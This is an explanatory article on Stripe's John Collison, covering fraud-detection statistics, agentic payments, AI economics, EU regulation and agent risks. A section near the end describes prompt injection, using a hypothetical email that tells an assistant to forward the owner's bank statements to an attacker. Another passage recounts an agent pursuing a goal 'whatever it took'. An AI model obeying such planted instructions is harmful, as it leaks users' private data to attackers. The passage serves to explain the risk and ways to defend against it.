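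Stripe first used the vectors to detect card testing, in which criminals make small charges to find out which stolen cards work. Sands gave the example of about 200 nearly identical charges of 30 or 50 cents, made about every 40 seconds from changing internet addresses. A big retailer may process hundreds of thousands of legitimate payments around them. No single charge looks suspicious, but a model that reads the vectors in sequence can detect that the 200 belong together.

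Sands said that detection of card testing at large businesses rose from 59% to 97%. Stripe advertised this gain of 38 percentage points as a 64% improvement, measured relative to the starting rate (38 ÷ 59 = 0.64). The drop in missed attacks is more striking, from 41% to 3%.

In the same announcement, Stripe said its older models had taken two years to cut card testing by 80%. That figure is a fall in the amount of card testing, while the 64% gain "practically overnight" is a rise in the share of attacks detected, so comparing the two doesn't show a leap in speed.

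The 97% figure also depends on knowing how many attacks there were. Sands said that Stripe first used the model internally to flag likely card testing, had experts check the flags, and trained its older system on the corrected labels. The older system then did much better, so some of the benefit came from better labels. Sands didn't explain how Stripe counts attacks that neither the models nor the experts noticed.

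Neither Sands nor the announcement gives a false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that the system wrongly blocks. Even at a low rate, Stripe could block more legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a retailer has 300,000 legitimate charges and 200 fraudulent ones. Catching 97% of the fraud would stop 194 charges, but wrongly blocking one legitimate charge in 1,000 would turn away 300. To block fewer legitimate payments, Stripe sometimes asks a suspicious-looking buyer for extra verification from their bank instead of refusing the payment. Sands said that when businesses turned this on, fraud fell by an average of 30% among US shoppers.

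Stripe has published less about the model's results since then. Sands reported that dispute rates for businesses on Stripe had fallen 17% in a year while online fraud rose about 15% across the industry, but she credited several defenses for the decline. The Stack interpreted Stripe's more detailed figures to mean that the large gains went to large businesses, and that the model otherwise did about as well as the older systems or slightly worse.

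Collison has said little about the model. The letter mentions it once, in a list of the AI systems behind Stripe's checkout and fraud tools. The Stack reports that when someone asked him about adversaries who use AI, he talked about new AI businesses instead.

### Legitimate and fraudulent agents

The model learned mostly from purchases by people, because its training data, as The Stack notes, largely predates agents with the authority to spend. The Stack also quotes Paolo Baldriga, who advises on AI for the consultancy Bain & Company. He warns that years of outdated fraud patterns could lead a model to block legitimate payments and miss fraudulent ones.

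Legitimate purchases by agents can look a lot like the fraud Sands described. The card testers in her example made many small, similar charges at regular intervals, as does an agent that pays for each data request. In another example, she said that a card whose owner lives in Palo Alto becomes suspicious when someone uses it in Boston to buy things the owner doesn't usually buy. An agent running in a distant data center and making its first purchase for a new customer could raise the same suspicion. Extra verification also works less well for agents, since it assumes that a person is available to respond.

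Stripe can partly avoid the problem by identifying the agent. A Shared Payment Token carries details of the agent that issued it and can include risk scores for the seller, such as the likelihood that a bot is using the credential. The seller then doesn't have to guess from behavior alone. This doesn't help when an agent uses an ordinary checkout page without identifying itself, as Amazon accuses Muse of doing.

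Marvin Duddek, who works with businesses on agentic commerce at Stripe, said at Sessions in April 2026 that the company had seen no material increase in fraud through agentic channels, partly because people were still involved in many of the purchases. He also said the token process would help Stripe stop new kinds of fraud. His point about people being involved still holds for Muse and Dots, which ask for approval every time, but it is little reassurance about delegation, where no one approves individual purchases. Beau Lebens, who runs the online-store platform WooCommerce, was more worried. Also speaking at Sessions, he said he expected agents to open up new kinds of fraud, at a scale and speed the industry hadn't seen before.

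## His views on AI progress, the economy and the risks of autonomous agents

Collison judges AI largely by how well it works inside Stripe, where progress differs by department. Engineering is furthest ahead. According to PPC Land, he said on Odd Lots that Stripe frequently fixes bugs without anyone opening a code editor. Sales teams have also adopted AI quickly, because they can measure whether it helps. Stripe has worked hard to make its internal data available to AI systems for finance, legal and risk work, but the results have been uneven.

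He discussed the differences on 30 April 2026, when he and Patrick closed the Sessions conference by interviewing Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two investors who now work at Meta. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, he says engineers are used to rebuilding their work around new tools. He expects salespeople to do well because customers value human contact. He says business travel survived the pandemic, despite predictions that it would die, because companies have to visit customers if their competitors do.

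Collison is frustrated by how AI models handle finance, where the data sit in spreadsheets. He said the models "make up numbers", though a little less often when told not to. On Odd Lots, he complained that a model can build a really nice spreadsheet in which the numbers "go completely wrong halfway through". He made both complaints in spring 2026, so they may not apply to newer models.

Stripe's transcript of the April conversation also attributes to Collison a story about buying a face scanner on eBay and getting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write new software for it. The story is almost certainly Friedman's, because he had just been praising eBay and Gross later mentions Friedman buying the camera there.

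### Why finance is harder to train than code

Collison asked his guests why AI companies couldn't train models for finance as they had for coding. Coding models improved through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The tasks and the scoring program make up an "environment". "I don't see why you can't have a good RL environment for finance," Collison said, calling finance "a very closed loop task".

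Friedman agreed that it was possible but said such environments are hard to make and need good people. He said the people who build AI already know math and software, which helped AI advance in those fields first. Gross was more doubtful because a company can't run its budget a million times to see which version works best, and he said checking a model's work takes a long time for anyone who lacks the context.

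Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, had told Collison in an earlier conversation on Cheeky Pint that code is unusual. Most of the context for a program is in one place, as text files, and an agent can see at once from errors and tests whether a change worked. By contrast, Taylor guessed that the information behind Stripe's annual letter had come from many separate systems.

Collison is right about part of finance. Matching invoices to bank payments has a correct answer that a program can check, so a model could train on millions of examples. But some accounting mistakes pass every automatic check. Suppose a company pays $2 million of next year's rent in advance, and a model counts it as a cost this year. The books still balance, but this year's profit is $2 million too low, and someone has to know what the payment was for to catch the mistake.

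### More new businesses

Collison argues that AI makes it cheaper to start a company, so there will be more companies, and smaller ones. His main figure, from Odd Lots, is that 71% more new businesses started on Stripe in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. "Our prediction is that you get more economic dynamism," he said.

The new companies also seem to be doing better. Stripe reports that businesses joining in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those joining in 2024. Twice as many reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue (subscription income projected over a year) within three months of launch.

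Collison and Emily Sands presented newer figures in their Stripe Sessions keynote, *Indexing the economy*, with Sands covering most of the startup data. Companies that incorporated in 2025 through Atlas, Stripe's incorporation service, were earning twice as much as the 2024 group had at the same stage, and the 2026 group was on track for five times the revenue of the 2025 group. Sands also cited figures from outside Stripe showing that new business registrations were up 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France. In the United States, nearly all the recent growth came from businesses with no employees.

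In February, an interviewer in The a16z Show's *John and Patrick Collison on Stripe's Growth, Agent Commerce* (2026) pointed out that Stripe's customers are not representative of the economy. The brothers accepted that there was "some of that composition effect". They explained that an established company often keeps its old payment system but chooses Stripe when it launches something new. Stripe then sees the new project but not the older business, which may be shrinking.

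The same effect could inflate the 71%. Suppose 1,000 companies start in one year and 20% of them choose Stripe, which gives Stripe 200. The next year 1,140 companies start and 30% choose Stripe, which gives it 342. The number of new businesses on Stripe rises by 71%, although the total number of new businesses rises by only 14%.

The national registration figures don't have this problem, and they show the same trend. But they can't show that AI is the cause. People who lose a job or can't find one often register as freelancers, so weak hiring can also produce more one-person firms. Collison said in the same keynote that the labor market was cooling, with US unemployment up about a percentage point in three years. He attributed this to excess hiring in 2021 and 2022, tighter immigration rules and persistently high interest rates, and thought AI was "probably not the dominant" cause.

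He also used Stripe's data to question the "K-shaped economy", the idea that wealthy shoppers are holding up consumer spending. The gap between high-income and low-income spending has been shrinking on Stripe. The data is useful evidence about online shopping, but it covers only purchases made through Stripe. Delta, which Collison mentioned himself, now earns more from premium seats than from economy.

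Collison told the audience that Stripe "processes almost 2% of global GDP". The figure compares Stripe's payment volume with global GDP, but it isn't a share of GDP because payment volume can count the same value more than once. If a customer pays an AI startup $100 and the startup pays a model developer $60, and both companies use Stripe, Stripe processes $160 while GDP counts only the final $100. Patrick acknowledged "some caveats around final goods" when he used a similar figure that afternoon.

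Patrick also suggested in February that people might look back on early 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. The word usually means the point at which AI begins to improve itself so quickly that nobody can predict what follows, but Patrick based his remark on how well new businesses were doing. Primack and Lawler report in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026) that Stripe told investors in August that the singularity had begun. TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) reports that Stripe dated the start to 1 January. John has used the word more lightly, closing Sessions by calling the conference "days 119 and 120 of the singularity".

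### The sorting machine

In the annual letter, the brothers describe competitive markets as a sorting machine. Customers choose what to buy, and profits, investment and talent then flow to the companies they prefer. Successful newcomers used to need decades to grow large or displace a household name. The Collisons argue that this now happens faster and that the winners pull further ahead.

Much of their evidence concerns how far ahead the winners are. John read aloud on Cheeky Pint that the most profitable third of listed US companies accounts for two-thirds of total market value, the highest share since the data began in 1963. The largest tenth of the S&P 500 earns about 59% of the index's profits. Delta and United made nearly all the profits of US airlines in 2025.

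These figures don't show that the sorting has sped up. An industry in which the same two companies lead for 30 years and slowly take all the profit would look just as concentrated, and Delta and United are both about a century old. Better evidence of faster sorting is that twice as many startups now reach $10 million within three months, though that covers only Stripe's customers.

In his keynote, Collison gave a reason to expect older companies to keep outcompeting new ones. He argued that when something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable, and he listed five that go with AI: chips, energy, private data, networks of buyers and sellers, and experience in running physical operations. He said, for example, that many companies could build the AI for a tractor, but John Deere already has tractors in fields across 130 countries. A new company may have none of the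 five. Cheap AI could therefore help many more people start businesses while most of the profit still goes to companies that were already large.

### Cheaper software, dearer tuition

Collison expects prices to diverge too. In the April conversation he predicted "massive deflation" in the things AI can help with and a Baumol effect elsewhere, and he advised against betting on cheaper university tuition.

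The economist William Baumol observed that costs rise in jobs where productivity doesn't, because employers in those jobs still have to compete for workers. Suppose a programmer and a tutor each earn $60 an hour. The programmer builds one feature an hour, so a feature costs $60. With AI the programmer builds three an hour, and competition for programmers pushes their pay to $90, so each feature costs $30. The tutor still teaches one lesson an hour, but some tutors will leave for software unless their pay rises too. If it also reaches $90, the same lesson costs 50% more than before.

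Gross answered "maybe". The prediction depends on software wages going up, and AI could push them down by doing programmers' work. If programmers' pay fell to $40, more of them would look for other jobs, and employers elsewhere would have less reason to raise wages. Gross thought some of them might move into manufacturing and make it more productive. Software prices look likely to fall in either case, as Collison predicted, but whether tuition rises depends on what happens to programmers' pay.

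### Whether AI is a bubble

"No one's looking for a refund of their tokens," Collison told Heath (2026), in *Why Stripe isn't worried about an AI bubble*. Tokens are the units of text that AI companies charge for. He meant that customers keep paying because they find the models useful.

That is good evidence of demand, but investors can lose money on a product customers love. If a customer pays $20 for tokens that save $50 of work, they won't want a refund, but if those tokens cost $30 to supply, the seller loses $10 on each sale.

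At Sessions, Collison also argued that investors in 2026 were rewarding profits, whereas during the dot-com boom the least profitable companies were briefly worth more than the most profitable ones. He called the markets "tediously rational". But a profitable company can still be overpriced, and investors can change their minds quickly. Collison said in the same talk that software companies had lost $1 trillion of market value in under 30 days in January, though in April they were taking more payments through Stripe than before the fall.

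The Collisons write in the letter that demand for software, computers and data centers drove nearly half of US growth in 2025. Spending on imported equipment does not add directly to US GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $70 million of that buys foreign equipment, only the other $30 million adds directly to GDP.

Collison also expects the productivity gains from AI to lag behind the spending on it. Thomas Edison began supplying electricity to lower Manhattan in 1882, but American productivity didn't surge until the 1910s, because factory owners first had to redesign buildings laid out for steam engines. Computers followed a similar pattern, and their productivity gains didn't show up in the statistics until the mid-1990s. He suspects that AI's gains will take far less than 30 years.

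The history is sound, but it makes his optimism hard to test, because he could credit AI if productivity rises and say companies are still reorganizing if it doesn't. He gave no date by which the gains should appear.

### The Republic of Permissions

In the annual letter, the Collisons also make a political argument that draws on the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025. Mokyr credits the Industrial Revolution partly to the Republic of Letters, the network of European scholars who shared ideas by correspondence. He also observed that superior technologies have often failed because regulators, committees and courts helped decide whether people could use them. The Collisons write that we now live in a "Republic of Permissions". They want faster and cheaper clinical trials, an overhaul of nuclear regulation, and fewer local rules against self-driving trucks and drones.

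They also want Europe to curtail the EU AI Act, which they call "well-intentioned yet counterproductive". The Act bans some uses of AI and places extra duties on systems for high-risk purposes such as hiring. Patrick has signed *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI*, an open letter from business leaders and researchers. Stripe also has a commercial interest in the issue, since all the top AI companies are its customers.

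The best argument for such rules is that competition responds only to customers. When software screens job applications, the customer is the employer who bought it. Good applicants whom the software wrongly rejects can't switch to a competitor, and they may never learn of the mistake. The employer may not notice either, because it never meets the people it turned away. Competition can't correct a harm that the buyer doesn't see, so someone else has to require testing.

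Defenders of the Act also dispute that it is what holds Europe back. A commentary in Fortune (2025) calls that claim "a red herring" and argues that startups are held back by ordinary bureaucracy across the single market, while common AI guidelines save them from dealing with different rules in each country. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) adds that delaying the Act would damage the EU's credibility without giving it the scale or capital to compete with the United States and China.

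The Collisons' letter partly supports this. They note that growth per person in rich countries has averaged about 1% a year since 2008, down from 2.8%, and they blame much of the slowdown on a shortage of capital after the financial crisis. Europe's weak growth therefore began long before the AI Act and, by their account, has another major cause.

The European Parliament has since moved partway towards the Collisons' position. In June 2026 it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which its supporters presented as simplification. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), by a critic who considers the Act excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only buy time.

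### Agents that can run any code

Collison's most direct comments on the risks of agents concern OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on users' own computers. It can remember earlier conversations, act without a prompt, and write and run its own code. In his keynote he cited 125,000 downloads of payment tools for OpenClaw in 12 weeks as a sign of demand for agents that buy things. But in the conversation with Taylor he called it "wildly insecure". He also found it funny that such an insecure project had a working memory when a new chat in ChatGPT or Gemini was still "basically a blank slate".

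Friedman told the Sessions audience that he had connected OpenClaw to the cameras in his house and told it to do whatever it took to make him drink more water. It ordered him to the kitchen, watched him drink a bottle, and sent him a picture with the words "Good job". Collison joked that Friedman had built "the paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that pursues a trivial goal at any cost.

He then asked how companies could sell something like this to the public. He saw a tension between a product that "won't get your hand burned on the stove" and one that can run any code. Friedman described two approaches: start with a safe product and slowly add abilities, or start with one that can do anything and slowly make it safer. Collison interrupted his description of the first to say it would be "so lame and boring and gimped". He was complaining about how the product would feel to use, and didn't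 go on to argue that companies should release unsafe agents.

For payments, the big companies have so far taken the cautious approach, since Muse and Dots both ask for approval every time.

Collison's keynote had already shown why a pause before acting can be useful. He asked Claude to research energy prices, and it bought market data for 4 cents and wrote a report. He told it to publish and sell the report, and only then thought to ask whether the data's license allowed that. It did, but if it hadn't, a faster agent might have put the report on sale before he asked.

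He had raised a related problem on Cheeky Pint in 2025 with Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes the coding agent Devin. Collison said that models made things up far less than they used to, but that people were still afraid to let one delete an old database table. He asked how to make large companies comfortable giving an agent enough power to be useful. Wu recommended keeping Devin away from live databases and having people review its changes, as they would a human engineer's.

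### Prompt injection

Friedman gave the sharpest warning at Sessions. He said that even the most advanced models were "trivially prompt injectable" and that he therefore never gave his agent access to an inbox that strangers could write to.

Prompt injection works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the owner's bank statements to an attacker's address. The agent should treat that line as part of the email. If it treats the line as an instruction instead, and has permission to send email, it will send the attacker the statements. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the email software.

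A shopping agent has the same weakness because it reads product pages and reviews that strangers wrote. Approval screens and payment tokens limit what an attacker can make it spend, but they don't stop it from revealing the user's home address while it is still comparing products.

Friedman was describing the models of April 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since. His precaution doesn't depend on how well a model resists instructions in strangers' messages, because an agent that can't read those messages can't obey them. But it also can't sort its owner's email, one of the main reasons to have a personal agent. Gross said that safety fears had already begun to slow large businesses' adoption of AI.

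### Catastrophic risk

In the annual letter, the two Sessions talks and PPC Land's account of the Odd Lots interview, Collison takes no position on catastrophic risk from AI, on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on whether developers should slow down. That is not evidence that he dismisses these questions. He interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for Cheeky Pint in October 2026, and the episode covers why no one has yet worked out how to safely contain superhuman models.

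Patrick has written more directly about what AI might do to people. *Collison on AI* (Mullenweg, 2026) quotes from an essay Patrick published in November, which describes Alexis de Tocqueville's fear that comfort would drain people of ambition. Mullenweg's title gives only the surname, so a reader could easily credit the essay to John.
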